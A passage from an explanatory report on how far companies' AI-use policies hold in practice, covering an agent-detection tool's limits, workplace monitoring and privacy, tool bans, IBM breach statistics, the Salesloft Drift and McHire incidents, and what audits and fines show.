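The perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector would work in a company. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also used some of the test cases to correct earlier versions of the tool. Because there were so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, even for similar agents.

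The timing of the scans also helped detection. In the main test, Agent Detector scanned the workstation within seconds of each agent starting, but in normal use it scans hourly. When the researchers scanned at random moments while an agent was working on and off, they caught it in only 15 of 40 scans. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector identifies them from the computer's temporary record of recent lookups. In the tests, that record lasted no more than five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that opens one such connection and keeps it open.

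The program missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, another that ran inside a virtual machine, and a third that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. It also does not monitor browsers, which Canale and Soulis leave to network controls. Our hypothetical insurer could therefore install it on every computer and still have no record of a handler pasting a medical report into a chatbot's website.

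### What monitoring costs in privacy

The insurer could catch that handler only with software that reads what staff send to websites. Such software also reads private messages, and an employee who uses a lunch break to ask a chatbot about an illness may reveal more to the employer than to the AI provider.

Agent Detector collects much less. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files, and it stores the name of an access key but not the key itself. But Canale and Soulis point out that its hourly findings form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. A manager could use that timeline to judge productivity rather than security.

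In the EU, the GDPR requires employers who monitor staff to have a legal basis, collect no more data than necessary and inform employees. Clicking "accept" on a notice does not count as free consent, because few employees can refuse their employer. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume they need a formal privacy risk assessment before installing a program like theirs. French employers with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council, and the French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

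Telling employees about monitoring may also help enforcement, because staff can follow a rule only if they know about it, and Agent Detector's notice links to the company's AI policy. Microsoft also has a tool for finding AI agents, but its guidance says that employees "are not notified or affected". Canale and Soulis have not yet tested whether their notice changes employees' behavior, and people may learn to click through it because it appears every hour.

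### The dispute over bans

Some companies have avoided much of this monitoring by blocking AI tools altogether. Nirschl and colleagues note that Samsung and JPMorgan blocked ChatGPT in the past. The argument for blocking is that it is the only rule a company can really enforce. An employer can check a block by trying to open the website, but it can enforce a rule against entering confidential data only if it knows what each employee types.

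The survey results offer some support for restricting how employees use AI tools. If 44% of employees admit to breaking AI policies, written rules alone don't ensure compliance. Nirschl and colleagues' respondents knew so little about how ChatGPT handles data that an employer would be unwise to rely on their judgement. The team opposes a complete block but concludes that training may not be enough and that companies also need to restrict use.

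David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", and recommended clear limits and open discussion with staff. The passages quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* recommend understanding why staff use the tools and offering secure alternatives, although the article called this a crackdown. The agency took a similar view of other unapproved technology before most companies had any AI rules. Its *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023) described technical controls as only part of the solution.

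Opponents of bans also argue that blocking AI tools leads staff to hide their use. Teramind reports that 45% of employees find workarounds when their employer restricts AI tools and that 48% say they would keep using them after an outright ban. Teramind has a commercial interest in high figures, and people may not do what they say they would. The Melbourne study, in which 61% had avoided revealing their use, is better evidence that concealment is common, but it does not show that bans cause it. The Australian government's guidance *Manage unapproved AI use* gives other reasons for secrecy, such as fear of looking lazy or less capable.

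Canale and Soulis support their case against bans with a model from Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, which covers staff who use personal AI accounts for work. The model has five levels, from a simple ban to a full set of technical controls, training and supervision. At each level, it estimates how much of the protection in published AI frameworks the company cannot enforce:

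enforcement gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven types of technical control in use)

The gap's starting value of 0.77 is based on the assumption that a company can enforce only a quarter of the frameworks' protection when employees use their own accounts. A ban leaves the gap at 0.77, while all seven types of control together reduce it to 0.08.

This result is limited as evidence against bans because Bello and Hastings assume that a ban has no technical controls, so it cannot reduce the gap in their model. Their seven types of control include web gateways that block AI sites, and by the same formula, a ban backed by such a gateway alone would have a gap of 0.67. The result therefore applies to bans without technical enforcement, and blocking is part of the solution in the model. Bello and Hastings say that their results show a direction and are not measurements.

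In 2026, an employee of an American community bank used a personal account and a personal device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. A block on the company network would not have stopped an upload from a personal device, but tighter access might have kept the data from reaching the device.

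The evidence that approved alternatives work better is also thin. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) predicts that companies offering simple, approved tools will have the fewest incidents, but that is a consultancy's opinion. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used consumer tools because they were used to them at home, and a new company tool may not change that habit. In the Melbourne study, 70% of the employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so some used both. Teramind reports that 67% of companies' AI activity runs through personal accounts on platforms the company already pays for. If that is even roughly right, employers need to make staff sign in with the company account as well as buy a licence.

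None of this evidence compares data leaks before and after a ban, or at companies with and without one. Until someone makes that comparison, the most defensible approach is to block unapproved tools and offer an approved one. Most employees who use unapproved tools probably mean no harm, and if a blocked page links to an approved assistant, they will often use it. Someone determined to use another tool can still photograph the screen with a phone, and blocking without an alternative gives ordinary staff a reason to do the same.

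The insurer could test this by introducing the approved assistant everywhere but blocking other AI sites in only half of its offices at first. Traffic records alone would make the block look successful, because they do not cover private phones. The insurer would also need to survey staff anonymously in both groups of offices, before and after the change, about whether they had put claim files into any other AI tool. If staff in the blocked offices reported doing this as much as staff in the other offices, the block would mainly have shifted the practice to phones.

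## Breaches, audits and penalties: whether the rules hold in practice

Surveys can show that staff break AI rules, but not how often a company loses data as a result. IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study, which has covered the security of companies' own AI since 2025, comes closer to measuring this. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, interviews people at organisations that have recently had a breach. IBM sponsors the study, and analyses and publishes the results. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells the kinds of identity, encryption and automation products that the latest edition's findings favour.

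### IBM's count of breaches involving AI

The table compares IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) with the 2026 edition.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| When the breaches happened | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Had a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
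| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Had an AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the 21% is a share of breached organisations (about 126 of the 602), not of companies in general. It is also separate from the headline finding in IBM's press release (2026) that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled". In those breaches, the attackers used AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice, and the target may have had no AI of its own.

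The rise from 13% to 21% may be real, but the study cannot establish it because Ponemon recruits a different, non-random sample each year. Its researchers also believe the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security. Better detection could also explain part of the increase. In 2025, a further 8% of organisations did not know whether their breach had involved an AI system, and some companies may since have started checking.

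The same caution applies to the apparent fall in finished AI policies. According to Emerging Europe, the share of organisations with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. Only 34% of organisations with a finished policy in 2025 regularly checked for unapproved AI, or about one in eight of the whole sample.

IBM has published two figures for how much shadow AI added to the cost of a breach in 2025. Breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Breaches involving shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. Only the second comparison has an equivalent in the 2026 figures, where the gap is $400,000.

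That comparison understates the difference because the average includes the shadow AI breaches. If 43% of the 2026 breaches involved shadow AI, the rest cost about $4.69 million on average, which makes the gap $700,000. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of about $240,000. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, since a large company with scattered data is likely to have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

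The 2025 edition also has a rough comparison between writing rules and carrying them out. Breaches cost about $147,000 less than average at organisations with AI governance policies, $192,000 less at those with AI governance technology, and $190,000 less at those with identity and access management, the systems that control who may open what. These figures are consistent with working controls protecting a company better than documents do. But IBM examined each factor separately, so a well-run company with all three would count towards all three savings.

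The most common causes of AI breaches were also ordinary. In the 2026 edition, 27% of the organisations with an AI breach reported a compromised application, plug-in or API (a connection through which programs exchange data), and the same share reported wrongly configured cloud systems. Attacks on the model itself were among the most expensive. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million on average, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million. These averages are based on few cases, since only about 126 organisations had an AI breach.

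### Why the 92% needs a comparison

The 92% alone does not prove that missing access controls cause AI breaches. Testing that would require knowing how many companies without a breach also lacked the controls.

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI and 100 of them have had an AI breach. Of those 100, 92 lacked access controls and 8 had them. The table shows three possibilities for the other 900.

| Unbreached companies without controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
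|---|---|---|
| 450 of 900 (50%) | 92 of 542 (17%) | 8 of 458 (1.7%) |
| 828 of 900 (92%) | 92 of 920 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| 891 of 900 (99%) | 92 of 983 (9%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The 92% is the same in all three rows. In the top row, companies without controls are about ten times as likely to have a breach as companies with them. In the middle row, the controls make no difference, and in the bottom row, companies with controls are more likely to have one.

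IBM has no figures for unbreached companies, but the figures for its whole 2026 sample are a partial substitute. In that sample, 40% of organisations, or about 241, used access controls on AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Only about 10 of these can be among the 126 organisations that had an AI breach. So about 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI breach, compared with 32% of those without.

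That difference is large and in the expected direction, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The organisations without an AI breach had all suffered some other kind, so they are not a sample of well-protected companies. The two questions may also have used different standards, since the 92% refers to "proper" controls. People answered after the event, and someone whose AI system has just been broken into is unlikely to call its access controls proper. Access controls probably do reduce AI breaches, but the main reason to think so is that an intruder cannot use a file or tool that the system blocks.

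### The Drift chatbot and the clause on outside providers

Individual cases show more clearly which rule failed. Drift, an AI chatbot from the software company Salesloft, answers visitors on business websites. Many of these businesses gave it an access token to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. SecurityWeek reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded material, added a guest user and explored the company's systems.

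From 8 August, the intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The intruder then searched the copies for passwords and cloud access keys, according to Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The tokens also gave the intruder access to a very small number of Google email accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

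The relevant rule was the commitment to vet outside AI providers, and particularly to limit what they can reach. The internet security company Cloudflare (2025), which used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact it, was one of hundreds of companies affected. The chatbot's credential let the intruder list everything stored in Cloudflare's Salesforce system and then, on 17 August, export the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The cases contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens, but the company found no sign that anyone had misused them.

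Cloudflare has not described how it vetted Drift, so it is not known whether the company followed its own purchasing rules. The chatbot probably had too much access, because a tool that passes on visitors' messages does not normally need to export every support case. Cloudflare wrote that "we are responsible for the choice of tools we use", and it now advises other companies to give outside applications the least access they need, accept connections only from expected internet addresses, and watch for unusually large exports.

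Customers learned about the theft slowly. On 20 August, Salesloft cancelled the tokens and published a notice about a "security issue" that asked customers to reconnect Drift. Salesloft did not mention in the notice that tokens had already been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site. Cloudflare heard from Salesloft and Salesforce on 23 August, six days after the export. A contract term on incident notice might have shortened the delay between 20 and 23 August, but it could not have helped before Salesloft discovered the theft.

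After the attack, Cloudflare removed all Salesloft software, disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, and reconnected services only with new credentials and stricter controls. It also began replacing those credentials every week. This limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it would not necessarily have stopped this attack, because the intruder took less than five days from the first login to the export.

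Nobody had to trick the chatbot's model. A company could have tested Drift thoroughly for prompt injection and still lost its customer records.

### The hiring chatbot and the clause on protecting data

More than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through the McHire website, according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai, which collects their details and gives them personality tests. In mid-2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the system behind the chatbot by guessing that the password for a Paradox.ai test account was "123456". Krebs on Security (2025) reported in July that the account exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

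The data was exposed but is not known to have been stolen. Paradox.ai said that the researchers had viewed five chats containing applicants' information, that it had no record of any other outsider using the account, and that nobody had published the data. IBM's study would not have counted a case this large either way, because its 2025 edition left out very large breaches. The largest it included involved about 114,000 records.

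The provider, Paradox.ai, almost certainly broke the clause promising to protect data from unauthorised access. The company said that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that it "should have been decommissioned". The account also should not have had such a weak password or given access to real applicants' conversations. Paradox.ai paid for penetration tests every year, in which specialists try to break in, but they missed the account each time.

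McDonald's and its franchisees could have done little about the password, since they did not run the system. But they could have asked Paradox.ai for a list of every account that could read applicants' chats and when each was last used to log in. If they had sent a questionnaire asking only whether access was restricted, Paradox.ai would probably have given a believable yes.

The changes that followed are less certain than in the Drift case. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that it had raised its security and password requirements several times since 2019 and now held its contractors to the same standards as its own staff. But Krebs on Security found that malware had stolen hundreds of mostly weak or reused passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025. The developer had once used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. The company said few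 of the stolen passwords still worked, and many may have predated the stricter rules. One, though, was for the company's central login system and ended in "202506", which suggests the developer had set it that month.

### The bank employee and the clause on approved tools

In a 2026 case, an employee of an American community bank uploaded customers' Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The case concerns a rule for staff. Clauses at Vermeg and ENISA would plainly forbid the upload, since both restrict the data that people may put into public AI tools.

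It is less clear whether the employee knowingly broke such a rule. An application can be "unapproved" because the bank has banned it or because nobody has assessed it. The employee may also have thought the policy didn't cover work done on a personal account and device, but using them removed most of the bank's protection.

The bank responded with technical controls on AI sites and customer data, so it had presumably relied at least partly on employees' judgement for both before the incident.

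In this case, unlike the other two, the company using the AI could have prevented the leak without a provider's help. Companies are also likely to undercount such incidents, because an upload from a private phone may leave no record that the employer can see. Using a stolen token, by contrast, leaves a record in the customer's system. At Cloudflare, investigators reconstructed the export from such records even though the intruder had tried to delete the evidence.

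### What outside auditors check

Paradox.ai's certificates did not prevent the exposure. In February 2019, the company announced that it had passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. It later told Krebs on Security that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. The researchers guessed the password six years after the audits, so the exposure does little to show that the auditors overlooked this account. It suggests instead that customers need to know when an audit took place and which people and systems it covered.

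ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, works similarly to ISO 27001. A company defines a scope, such as one department or service, and within it must assign responsibilities, assess AI risks, choose controls, and review and correct its own work. An outside auditor interviews staff and inspects records to judge whether this management system exists and meets the standard. The certificate applies only to the stated scope. Iberdrola's first certificate covered a single global process, so it isn't evidence about AI elsewhere in the group.

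Such a certificate is fairly good evidence that the clauses within its scope have owners and procedures, which is the second level of enforcement. It is weaker evidence that each control is running. For example, an auditor might confirm that our hypothetical insurer tests its claims assistant before release, and read the latest test report, without checking how the assistant handles a malicious invoice.

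Enel has a check that examines daily operations more closely. Each year the accounting firm KPMG examines the company's cyber processes and issues an ISAE 3402 Type 2 report. ISAE 3402 is an international standard for reporting on controls at companies that provide services to others, and accountants designed it mainly for controls that affect customers' financial reporting. A Type 1 report describes the controls and judges their design at a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually by sampling.

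If a control requires a manager to approve every new account, the auditor might pick 25 of the accounts created that year and ask for the approvals. The report would list any missing approvals as exceptions. This is evidence for the third level of enforcement, and much stronger evidence than a policy which only states that managers approve new accounts. But a sample of new accounts would never include one that had been unused since 2019. Auditors test the controls that the company has described, so they would check for old accounts only if the company had described a control for finding them.

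Enel's public description of the report does not mention AI. The general controls the report covers may well protect the computers that run Enel's models, since Enel places the models inside the same security perimeter. The report would then be relevant to the theft of a model file, but it would not show whether anybody had poisoned the training data or whether an assistant obeys instructions hidden in a document. Even a report that covered AI systems could leave out the outside model provider, because the standard lets a company exclude a subcontractor's controls if it discloses the exclusion in the report.

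To learn how a given model behaves under attack, a buyer needs test results for that model version and the application around it, which neither kind of audit provides. Selected outside specialists also help Enel look for technical vulnerabilities throughout its office and industrial systems. This work could include attacks on an AI assistant if the company asked for them. A customer reading any of these reports should check the name of the system, the period, the exceptions and the exclusions before relying on the auditor's opinion.

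Annual checks also leave long gaps. IBM's 2026 report found that the share of malicious breaches in which attackers used AI had risen by 56% in a year, and IBM warned that AI is making attacks faster and cheaper to launch. A yearly review may still be enough for a policy's principles, but probably not for its deadlines, such as how quickly staff must fix a known fault or cancel a leaked key.

### Fines, lost business and discipline

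In IBM's 2025 sample, 32% of data breaches led to a fine, and just under half of those fines exceeded $100,000. The rest were no more than about 2% of the cost of an average breach. In IBM's 2026 report, more than one in five organisations that had a shadow AI incident reported paying a fine, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

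These figures do not show that regulators punish companies for breaking their own AI policies, or even for weak AI security. A company that loses customers' details through a chatbot may be fined for losing personal data or for telling people too late, and the chatbot may be incidental. Regulators in the EU cannot enforce the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a case about poorly protected AI would normally rest on data protection law or, for banks and insurers, on DORA.

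A company can also be penalised for what it says about its security. Consumer and securities laws in many countries prohibit misleading statements, which can include those in a published AI policy. An investigator could check Enel's description of its controls more easily than Iberdrola's promise to "endeavour", so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

Suppliers can lose business much faster than a regulator can complete an investigation. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft cancelled the tokens for its Drift chatbot and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Within days, customers such as Cloudflare had deleted Salesloft's software. Drift also went offline for a time. The pressure on Salesloft was severe, but it eased in part on 7 September, when Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft's other products. Customers who depended on those products presumably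 wanted them back.

Discipline inside companies is the hardest penalty to study. Employers generally keep personnel cases confidential, so the cases that become public would be a poor guide to how often companies enforce their AI rules. Employers could publish totals without naming anyone. Konecta, whose policy says that breaches "will be subject to" disciplinary measures, could report each year how many suspected breaches it received, how many it confirmed and what it did about them. The group has many thousands of employees, so it would need to explain a total of zero, particularly when 44% of workers in the Melbourne and KPMG survey admitted breaking their employer's AI policies.
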